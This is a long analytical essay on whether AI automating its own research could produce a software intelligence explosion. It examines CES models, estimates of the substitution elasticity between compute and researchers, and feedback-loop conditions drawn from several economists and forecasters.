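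They give no calculation for the fourth step. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's April 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, tried to reconstruct it. He converted the sigma of 0.7 into a rho of -0.4, gave thinking and compute equal weights, and got a ceiling of about 6. (Without rounding, rho is -0.43 and the ceiling is 5.) On this reading, software progress could never become very fast and would slow near the ceiling as ideas became harder to find.

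Davidson says he is not sure that this is what Epoch AI meant. His ceiling limits the pace of progress, while Epoch AI's claim is about the total gain in efficiency before acceleration stops. Calculating that gain directly supports the claim fairly well. If AI does all the thinking, so that L grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress accelerates only while the extra labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With rho_out at -0.4, equal weights and a return to research of 3, acceleration ends once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold. With a return of about 3.5, it ends after a tenfold rise. Acceleration never begins with a return of 1, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

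### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research at all, partly because they cover short periods and small changes in the input ratio. His replies about compute itself are more interesting.

One argument is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a way to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better algorithms would then increase both inputs of the outer function. If efficiency rose tenfold, AI labour and the number of experiments would each rise tenfold, and so would research effort, at any rho. If the number of experiments were fixed, research effort would rise only 2.4-fold at rho = -0.4.

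A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. Whitfill and Wu turn this into a second version of their model, in which the number of useful experiments is

x × (research compute / training compute)

Better algorithms increase the effective amount of both kinds of compute by the same proportion, so the number stays the same. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If they can extrapolate well enough from runs a thousandth of the frontier size, x is 1,000.

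Davidson replies that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, x would then keep rising. A large but constant x would not add to the speed-up, because the baseline already includes it.

There is some evidence against a steadily rising x. Gundlach and co-authors, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only large models, small experiments will miss them. Another possible explanation, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods suited to large models because companies kept building larger ones. If hardware were fixed, researchers might look for other methods.

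Davidson also argues that if the sceptic's answer were right, algorithmic progress would have slowed over the past decade, and it has not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over that time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson also posted the note, objected that the number need not have fallen within a single company. A laboratory that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's scale. Davidson thought laboratories had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but said he was not confident.

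The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 supports the commenter's view. If experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, the company could have run 900 experiments at 1 per cent of the combined size of those runs. Near-frontier experiments do not seem to have been scarce enough for us to expect progress to stall, so we can learn little from the fact that it continued.

In another reply, Davidson infers rho from the maximum speed-up that extra researchers could produce. He imagines a company that gets trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no more chips. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design better ones, come up with better ideas and optimise every layer of the software. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that progress would be less than ten times as fast, which rules out rho below about -0.3. He also finds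 a maximum below 30 times somewhat implausible, which would rule out values below -0.2. He is not surprised that manufacturing gives lower values, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That gain alone would reach the ceiling at rho = -0.4. But this is a small set of guesses, and the argument as a whole relies on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, in place of an uncertain estimate of rho. He accepts that a sceptic could maintain that the ceiling is low.

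Davidson's last reply is that some ways of improving AI need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks) and using a model's own output to produce training data. The CES function with a negative rho describes a process limited by its scarcest input, but AI could keep improving if just one of these routes worked well. This is a fair criticism of applying a single rho to all AI research. It helps the case for an explosion only if at least one route that needs few large experiments yields large improvements before it runs out, and he does not show that any of them does.

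Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he credits to Ryan Greenblatt, in which unlimited AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no computing power for experiments. As Davidson says, this is not feasible. AI researchers run on chips themselves, and would use far more computing power on the arithmetic than the experiment would have needed.

These replies are Davidson's main grounds for putting rho between -0.2 and 0. An earlier report he co-wrote had assumed exactly 0, which he now considers a little too high. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

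Effective training compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so with fixed hardware the whole increase has to come from algorithms. If efficiency currently triples each year, a 100,000-fold gain in one year would require algorithms to improve more than ten times as fast as they do now. A ceiling of 6 on the speed-up rules that out, while a ceiling of 32 allows it, at least before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. But estimates of current progress go as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, the same gain would need only a fivefold speed-up, which just fits under a ceiling of 5.7. So part of the disagreement about whether an explosion is possible comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now.

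### Does a low rho fit AI's own history?

The CES function treats its inputs symmetrically, so if a shortage of compute limits the gains from adding research labour, a shortage of labour must also limit the gains from adding compute. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion used this symmetry to check whether a low rho fits the historical record. The commenter estimated that in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold and human labour at the frontier perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

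If thinking and compute have equal shares of research value today, rho_out is -0.4, and labour has grown 1,000-fold, the model implies that compute was so scarce in 2012 that labour's share was 1 per cent. Doubling the number of researchers then would have raised research effort by 0.6 per cent, or by only 6 per cent if rho_out were -0.2. The commenter thought it obvious that more researchers would have helped a good deal even with far less compute.

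If we assume instead that the shares were equal in 2012, compute's share today should be about 1 per cent, and AI companies should be spending very little on chips. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training models.

Another participant replied that chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so companies would use more of them per person unless the two were perfect complements. That is true, but compute per researcher rose about 100,000-fold on these figures. With a rho of -0.4, and so a sigma of 0.71, the relative price of compute would have had to fall ten-million-fold to cause that rise, far more than cheaper chips and higher salaries can plausibly account for. Whitfill and Wu have since tried to measure the response to prices, and got opposite results for raw compute and near-frontier experiments.

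A defender could also say that better tools made each researcher more productive, so effective labour kept pace with compute. On the same figures, that would require each researcher to be about 100,000 times as productive as in 2012.

Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple version of the model, and took it as a further reason to put rho above -0.2. He thought it much weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If each experiment uses 1 per cent of the compute of a frontier training run, the number a laboratory can run is 100 times its total compute divided by the compute for that training run. Because both amounts of compute have grown enormously, he guessed that the number of experiments had stayed about level or fallen slightly over the past decade. Labour grew perhaps 100-fold over the same period, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated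 work and lower average researcher quality.

A low rho can easily accommodate a tenfold relative increase. If the shares were equal at the start and rho_out is -0.4, labour's share would now be 28 per cent. This is close to the one third of training costs that goes on salaries, though the match depends on assuming equal starting shares. The same version explains why companies keep spending more on chips, because each generation of models makes a near-frontier experiment more expensive.

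The near-frontier version of the CES function, in which better algorithms do not produce more useful experiments, fits the history best. Davidson's reply about efficiency works against the simple version, but the history already counts against that version. For his reply to work against the near-frontier version, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller experiments. The argument over the ceiling largely depends on whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, which Cunningham and colleagues consider unclear.

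The commenter also objected to the baseline. In the commenter's example, a world has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. Someone there could set rho to -0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligences would do research only a few times faster than Bob. Real AI companies already do research much faster than that.

Davidson answered that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world, where most of the chips would sit idle, but are reasonable in ours, because companies pay high salaries for top researchers while those researchers ask for more compute. This fits the formula, in which the ceiling at rho = -0.4 is 100,000 if labour's share of research value is 99 per cent. But the ceiling's sensitivity to labour's share also makes his own figures less secure. If that share today is a third instead of a half, the ceiling falls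 from 5.7 to 2.8 at rho = -0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at rho = -0.2. He would then need a rho above about -0.18 to avoid the ceilings below 10 that he finds implausible.

In a third thought experiment, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. He or she argued that a company whose staff were better than OpenAI's by the same margin should be about ten times faster, because it would be strange if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the human level.

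A CES function does not require the gains from more thinking labour to run out at that point, but it does make them smaller than the losses from having less. At rho = -0.4 with equal weights, a tenth of the thinking labour makes research 4.1 times slower, while ten times as much makes it 2.4 times faster. Davidson considers the case of the aliens the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. That version implies that the aliens would gain almost nothing from more compute, but he thinks they could use it to search automatically through many designs. Evolution produced intelligence by trial and error with hardly any thinking. He still thinks a defender of the CES function could accept the implication.

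### Other shapes for the function

The commenter suggested that a low ceiling on thinking might survive in a function that is not symmetric. More compute would always speed up research, and labour would multiply the result by a factor that levels off. In symbols, this is roughly

R = f(E) × g(L)

where f grows without limit and g does not. If g levels off at ten times its present value, no amount of thinking makes research more than ten times as fast on today's chips. More chips still help, however few researchers there are. The function therefore allows for 13 years of rapid growth in compute without implying that labour was worthless at the beginning of it.

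It has the odd implication that extra researchers eventually add nothing, even if chips and researchers increase together. The commenter found this a bit wild. Davidson found it less strange, because there may be a point where researchers learn nothing from smaller experiments and nobody can design better ones, but he doubted that this would matter before research was ten times as fast.

Davidson sketched another form, for the case where time is the constraint because experiments have to run in sequence, as in Trammell's argument. Davidson wrote weekly progress as

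log(1000 + L^0.5 E^0.5)

Taken literally, this formula gives positive progress with no researchers and no chips. Subtracting log(1000) fixes that and keeps the shape he wanted, with gains that are nearly proportional at first and then diminish steeply. Combined effort, L^0.5 E^0.5, has no natural unit here, so someone has to choose a value for today's research. Making progress ten times as fast with the same chips takes about 250 times as much thinking labour if that value is 100, and about a million times as much if it is 1,000.

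Davidson does not believe in this function himself. If it applied to other sciences, there would be no reason to expand research beyond some point, and he knows of no case where that has happened. He also thinks it underestimates how much better and faster experiments could become. And it is a strong argument against an explosion only if one chooses the constant so that today's researchers are far more productive than the slow aliens, while superintelligent researchers would be hardly more productive than today's.

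## When a speed-up feeds on itself

The earlier calculations treated AI labour as a quantity that the forecaster chooses. In practice it also depends on research, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then look for still better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, the result is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of technology keeps rising while human labour and hardware stay fixed.

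### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI labour N is proportional to the technology level A, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI labour the same chips can supply. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = delta R^lambda A^(phi - 1)

When A rises by 1 per cent, so does N, and research effort R rises by e per cent, where e is the elasticity of research effort to AI labour. The extra effort raises g by lambda e per cent, while the greater difficulty of new ideas lowers it by 1 - phi per cent. Growth therefore speeds up if

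phi + lambda e > 1

In other words, e must be above (1 - phi)/lambda, which is the inverse of the return to research. If the return is 2, AI's share of research value must be above one half. If the return is 1, that share would have to be above 1, which is impossible in a CES function.

Rho affects the condition only through e. If phi = 0.7, lambda = 0.8, a = 0.5 and H = 1, growth speeds up as long as e is above 0.375. If the laboratory starts with N = 1, e is 0.5 for every rho, so growth speeds up at first. When rho is negative, e then falls as N grows and reaches 0.375 at N = 0.6^(1/rho).

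| rho | N at which acceleration stops | Peak growth rate, as a multiple of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| -0.5 | 2.8 | 1.05 |
| -0.2 | 13 | 1.13 |
| -0.1 | 165 | 1.29 |
| -0.05 | 27,000 | 1.66 |
| 0 | never | no limit |

The acceleration is weak even where it lasts a long time. At rho = -0.2, growth peaks at 13 per cent above its starting rate and falls back to that rate by the time N reaches about 185. Under Cobb-Douglas, growth never stops accelerating, but a tenfold rise in N makes it only 26 per cent faster.

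Small gains of this kind still compound. If efficiency is initially tripling every year, it becomes infinite after about nine years in the Cobb-Douglas equation, and after about two years and seven months with perfect substitutes. Real efficiency can't become infinite, so the equation must have stopped describing the world by then.

### Why the long-run conditions jump at rho = 0

Whitfill and Wu derive conditions for explosive growth in the long run, using a CES function of thinking labour and computing power. AI replaces human researchers perfectly in their model, and the stock of chips is fixed. With b as the weight on thinking labour, growth is explosive if

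- phi > 1, when sigma is below 1 (rho below 0)
- phi + b lambda > 1, when sigma is 1 (rho = 0)
- phi + lambda > 1, when sigma is above 1 (rho above 0)

All three conditions have the form phi + lambda e > 1, where e is now the elasticity of research effort with respect to thinking labour. In the long run, e is 0, b or 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider phi above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI. They think phi + lambda may well be above 1, citing work by Erdil and co-authors, though the evidence is mixed. They conclude that a software-only explosion is plausible if sigma is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1.

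With phi = 0.7, lambda = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the left-hand sides are 0.7 for negative rho, 1.1 for rho = 0 and 1.5 for positive rho. In the model, an explosion is therefore certain if rho is 0 and impossible if rho is -0.001, although no experiment could distinguish the two values.

The jump comes from letting technology grow without limit before comparing values of rho, the same order-of-limits problem as with Cobb-Douglas. At any fixed amount of thinking labour, e changes smoothly with rho. When thinking labour has grown 1,000-fold, e is 0.483 at rho = -0.01, 0.5 at rho = 0 and 0.517 at rho = 0.01, so growth is still speeding up in all three cases. At rho = -0.01, growth would keep speeding up until thinking labour had grown about 10^22-fold.

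Conversely, when rho is positive, growth can slow substantially before it explodes. Suppose phi is 0.5, lambda is 0.8, b is 0.5 and rho is 0.05. The sum phi + lambda is 1.3, which meets the long-run condition for an explosion. But phi + lambda e starts at 0.9, below 1, so growth slows until thinking labour has risen about 27,000-fold. By then the growth rate has fallen by 40 per cent.

A forecaster therefore needs to know how far technology can advance before e crosses the threshold, and whether something else will stop progress first. For the 100,000-fold rise in Forethought's definition of a software intelligence explosion, the forecaster can treat a rho of -0.01 as zero, but not a rho of -0.2.

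The choice of the second input can matter more than the sign of rho. If better algorithms multiply useful experiments as well as AI labour, as Davidson suggests, the speed-up feeds on itself when phi + lambda > 1, even if sigma is below 1. In the near-frontier version, where the number of useful experiments stays fixed, phi must still exceed 1.

### When AI can perform more of the tasks

When human labour limits research, AI can ease that limit by learning to do more of the tasks. In the task-based CES function with phi = 0.7, lambda = 0.8 and rho = -0.5, growth starts to accelerate when the AI workforce, N, passes 0.6 times the human workforce, H, because a smaller AI workforce adds too little to the total. If m, the share of tasks AI can perform, is constant, the acceleration ends when N reaches about 2.8 H for m = 0.5, 2,000 H for m = 0.9 and 2.7 million H for m = 0.99. Growth peaks at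 about seven times its rate at N = H when m = 0.9, but only 5 per cent above that rate when m = 0.5.

Tadepalli lets m rise as technology improves:

1 - m = A^(-mu)

N = c A^eta

Mu measures progress in capability, meaning how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Eta measures progress in efficiency, meaning how quickly the AI labour from a fixed stock of chips grows. Human labour is fixed, and sigma, the elasticity between tasks, is below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both of these:

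- **Efficiency:** lambda eta > 1 - phi
- **Capability:** lambda mu > (1 - sigma)(1 - phi)

Both come from upper limits on research effort. Effort can't exceed H + N, which eventually grows in proportion to A^eta. It also can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks, H (1 - m)^(-1/(1 - sigma)), which grows in proportion to A^(mu/(1 - sigma)). In the long run, effort grows at the slower of these two rates, and the speed-up feeds on itself only if that rate is faster than the rate at which new ideas get harder to find.

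If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks it can perform, and the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, which economists call a Baumol effect. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, the laboratory spreads a nearly fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed and growth slows.

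The capability condition can be quite easy to meet. With phi = 0.7, lambda = 0.8 and rho = -0.5, each doubling of A has to remove at least 8 per cent of the remaining human-only work. The figure is 12 per cent at rho = -1 and 4 per cent at rho = -0.2. So an explosion is possible here even with a negative rho and phi below 1. Whitfill and Wu find an explosion harder to achieve because nothing in their model relieves the shortage of computing power.

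Explosive growth does not require full automation either. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always require people, but growth can still explode if their share shrinks fast enough.

### Are the two conditions met?

Technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure phi, eta and mu separately. Tadepalli therefore rewrites each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is lambda eta/(1 - phi), and the capability return is lambda mu/[(1 - sigma)(1 - phi)].

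When technology grows at a steady rate, lambda times the growth rate of research effort equals (1 - phi) times the growth rate of technology. The efficiency return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold. This is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. Research effort grows by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, judging by staff numbers at leading AI companies. The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which is barely enough for the speed-up to feed on itself.

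Capability is harder to measure, because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. With sigma at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

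Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that cover the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, the capability condition alone in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he had to choose.

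Learning the exact value of sigma would remove only about 2 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 45 per cent for the rate of efficiency progress. Sigma matters so little because it affects only the capability return, which is higher than the efficiency return in 80 per cent of the draws and usually higher than it needs to be for the speed-up to feed on itself. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability return would still be about 1.35 if sigma were zero.

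This result applies only to substitution between tasks, in a model without experimental compute, so it does not show that substitution between thinking and computing power is unimportant. It also concerns only whether growth eventually explodes, and sigma still affects how fast research goes in the meantime.

The estimated efficiency return depends heavily on how research inputs and efficiency gains are measured. Counting experimental compute as a research input would raise the growth of research effort to about 1.15 and lower the return to 0.8. The four efficiency estimates range from 0.09 to 1.17. The lowest counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, and using it alone would give a return of about 0.1. This measure may be too strict, since a company with a fixed stock of chips could still benefit from methods that work only in large models. But if finding more such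 methods requires ever larger models, the historical rate overstates what software research could achieve on today's chips.

The capability estimate has weak points too. The figure for how much work each doubling of the horizon automates is based on only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability return to about 1.4. METR says that its tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope, which probably makes them easier to automate than much of research.

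### Measuring the loop directly

Cunningham and colleagues draw the research process as a network in which each arrow is an elasticity, instead of choosing a CES function. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms directly, with elasticity phi, and indirectly by making AI more capable. The strength of an indirect path is the product of the elasticities along it. Growth accelerates if the strengths of all the paths add up to more than 1.

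The condition phi + lambda e > 1 is a special case of a more general condition that depends only on today's elasticities. A company could try to measure these without knowing how human labour, AI labour and computing power combine. A forecaster would need rho only to predict how the elasticities will change.

For AI research, the condition becomes

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

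Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they find rises by about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.72 (one unit in natural logarithms). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

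Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but by 2026 Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain, and engineering is only part of research.

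However, 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, and acceleration depends on the current rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the rate over those points would be about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. There is some sign of such a trend in a study by Favaro and Clark, where Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than people 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

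The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, but one figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite is a tenfold annual increase. With that figure, and research effort still tripling each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would be enough. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable on their central figures, but that one change would reverse it.

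The same numbers show how much of research AI would have to account for. In their model, N = K C^gamma with gamma between 0.15 and 0.3, so an extra point on the index raises research effort by gamma times AI's share of research value. Reaching 15 per cent requires a share of about one half if gamma is 0.3, and even a share of 100 per cent falls just short if gamma is 0.15. When rho is negative, AI's share tends to fall as AI labour becomes abundant, unless AI learns to do more tasks.

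### Accelerations that run out

Growth can also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In their example, a training process has two necessary parts, and AI helps improve the algorithms for only one. The compute required for the two parts adds up, as in a CES function with rho = -1, so if each part uses half of the compute, progress on one can at most double overall efficiency.

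Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI probably helps most with changes that are easy to test, so early gains may come mainly from these.

Fixed training compute could also break the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms make a model more capable only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. Past that limit, AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but their successors would be no more capable until the company had more chips, whatever the value of rho in the research function.

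Trammell's limit on parallel work can also stop an acceleration, whatever the value of rho. Suppose AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, with phi = 0.7, lambda = 0.8 and a = 0.5 as before, but the laboratory can coordinate at most ten times its initial research effort. Growth peaks at 2.6 times its starting rate when N reaches 19, then slows.

The limit may rise as technology advances. If parallelization technology, the means of dividing up research and combining the results, improves by p per cent whenever A rises by 1 per cent, the condition becomes phi + lambda p > 1 once the limit binds. In the example, p must be above 0.375. But some of the improvement would have to come from faster chips, which a software-only loop cannot supply. Trammell therefore argues only that limits to parallel work could delay an explosion, not that they would prevent one.

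### Feedback through the wider economy

Over a longer period, hardware does not stay fixed, because companies can spend the revenue from more capable AI on chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress in one technology can speed up progress in others.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to algorithms, data and the three uses of computing power. For each pair, an elasticity gives the percentage rise in additions to one stock when the other is 1 per cent larger. The dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

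Suppose 1 per cent more software raises new software by 0.8 per cent and new hardware by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more hardware raises new hardware by 0.8 per cent and new software by 0.3 per cent. Neither loop could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8 is below 1. Together they can, because the largest eigenvalue of the combined system is 1.1. A weak software loop therefore does not rule out acceleration once companies can buy more chips.

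Estimating the extra loops also requires more evidence. Cunningham and colleagues count five additional elasticities, including the effect of AI capability on economic output, for which there is little direct evidence. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. More chips would also do little to relieve a shortage of people, so any task that still requires a human could remain a bottleneck.

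In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study how quickly such human bottlenecks might disappear from the whole economy. In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, and the elasticity between tasks is below 1. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself brings no gain, but the firm benefits afterwards because machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

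The March 2026 version of the paper forecasts that economic growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, the paper forecasts that incomes will become infinite around 2060. Jones and Tonetti consider even that slow for such an extreme assumption, and attribute the delay to "weak links", the slowly improving tasks that hold back everything else.

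In the January version, which used a sigma of 0.5 (a rho of -1), acceleration raised output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060. Jones and Tonetti also compared three long-run scenarios. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, while in another, people always do a small set of tasks and growth falls to the rate at which people improve. Output per person was almost the same in all three for the first 75 years. As with the jump at rho = 0, forecasts can be nearly identical for decades even when the long-run outcomes are opposite.

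A simpler calculation in the same version shows how much the weak links limit output. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and infinite productivity on its tasks would raise output by about 2 per cent. Infinite productivity on thinking tasks worth a third of the economy would multiply output by 1.5 at a sigma of 0.5 and by 3.4 at a sigma of 0.75. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

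Tadepalli finds an explosion plausible, while Jones and Tonetti find a slow acceleration. Their values of sigma are close, at 0.61 and 0.5, so sigma does not explain the difference. The models differ far more in how quickly machines take over human work. In the January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, American businesses automate about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry about 4.2 per cent. Tadepalli's central figures imply that software progress alone automates about 69 per cent of the remaining human research tasks each year. At these rates, and with each paper's own sigma, the ceiling on what the same people can produce rises by about 3.4 per cent a year for American businesses and about twentyfold a year for AI research.

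Neither rate of automation is well measured. Jones and Tonetti obtained theirs by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". Tadepalli's rate comes from tasks tidier than real research. The true gap is probably smaller, but some gap is likely because AI researchers work mostly on computers, while much of the economy consists of jobs like caring for patients and rewiring buildings.

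Both forecasts could therefore be right about their own subject. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI would improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, writing software and proving theorems, where results are easy to check, and much more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

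## What the evidence says about rho

No one appears to have estimated rho for AI labour against human research labour. The estimates that exist concern other pairs of inputs.

| Pair of inputs | Basis | sigma | rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute and researchers | four AI companies, 2014 to 2024 | 2.58 | 0.61 |
| Near-frontier experiments and researchers | the same companies and years | about 0 | minus infinity |
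| Coding and other research work | code output at Anthropic, 2026 | at least 0.5 | at least -1 |
| Capital and labour | American factories | 0.7 | -0.43 |
| AI labour and human research labour | none | unknown | unknown |

Part of the reason is that AI labour is so new. Whitfill and Wu, who produced the first two rows, assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025, so their data can't contain any substitution between AI and people. When a reader of an online version of their paper asked what would happen if AI replaced researchers only imperfectly, one of them replied that the question was important but that they didn't have a good idea of what the function combining AI and human labour looks like.

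### Compute and researchers at four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate sigma from how companies responded to changes in relative prices. If companies minimise their costs, the relation is a straight line in logarithms:

ln(E/H) = constant + sigma ln(w/r)

Here E is experimental compute, H is the number of employees, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of computation. The line is fitted to 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each company has its own constant, which allows for lasting differences in productivity between companies.

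The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and researchers would be strong gross substitutes. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second, near-frontier version replaces compute with the number of useful experiments, which is proportional to E/T, where T is training compute. The same cost minimisation then gives

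ln(E/H) = constant + sigma ln(w/r) + (1 - sigma) ln T

This time the estimate of sigma is -0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If sigma is zero, research needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One version measures this input as computation, which was getting cheaper. When a cheaper input takes a larger share of spending, the inputs are gross substitutes. The other version measures it as near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive, so the same growing share implies that the inputs are gross complements. The choice of version therefore determines the sign of rho before the regression is run.

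### How much the data can support

Companies do not publish how much compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume it is a third of training compute for every company and year, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. They call this their coarsest variable.

The assumption weakens the second version most, because setting E = T/3 means that every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so it is unsurprising that the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation.

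At a given level of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when people became more expensive relative to computation. This comparison is all that remains to determine sigma, but the headcounts include product and operations staff, and a company hires more of those when its sales grow, whatever the elasticity in research.

The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, 27 times the ratio that Whitfill and Wu use. Being off by the same factor everywhere would change only the constant, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate of sigma could be wrong in both versions.

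The data on wages and compute prices are patchy too. Financial statements give reliable wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used cloud rental rates as compute prices, and partly guessed which chips each company used.

They repeated the analysis in several ways. The table gives sigma with its standard error in brackets.

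| Analysis | Compute version | Near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | -0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | -0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | -0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | -0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 (0.10) | -0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

In the compute version, a different way of pricing compute moves sigma below 1 and changes rho from 0.61 to -0.12, so it is hard to accept Whitfill and Wu's description of the results as qualitatively similar in every case. In the sample from 2020 onwards, the margin of error for sigma easily includes 1.

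Some hidden factor, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both wages and the use of compute. To address this, the estimates in the last row use variation in local wages for skilled workers, which such a factor is less likely to affect. The results barely change, although in the near-frontier version local wages predict the price ratio slightly less strongly than the usual statistical standard requires.

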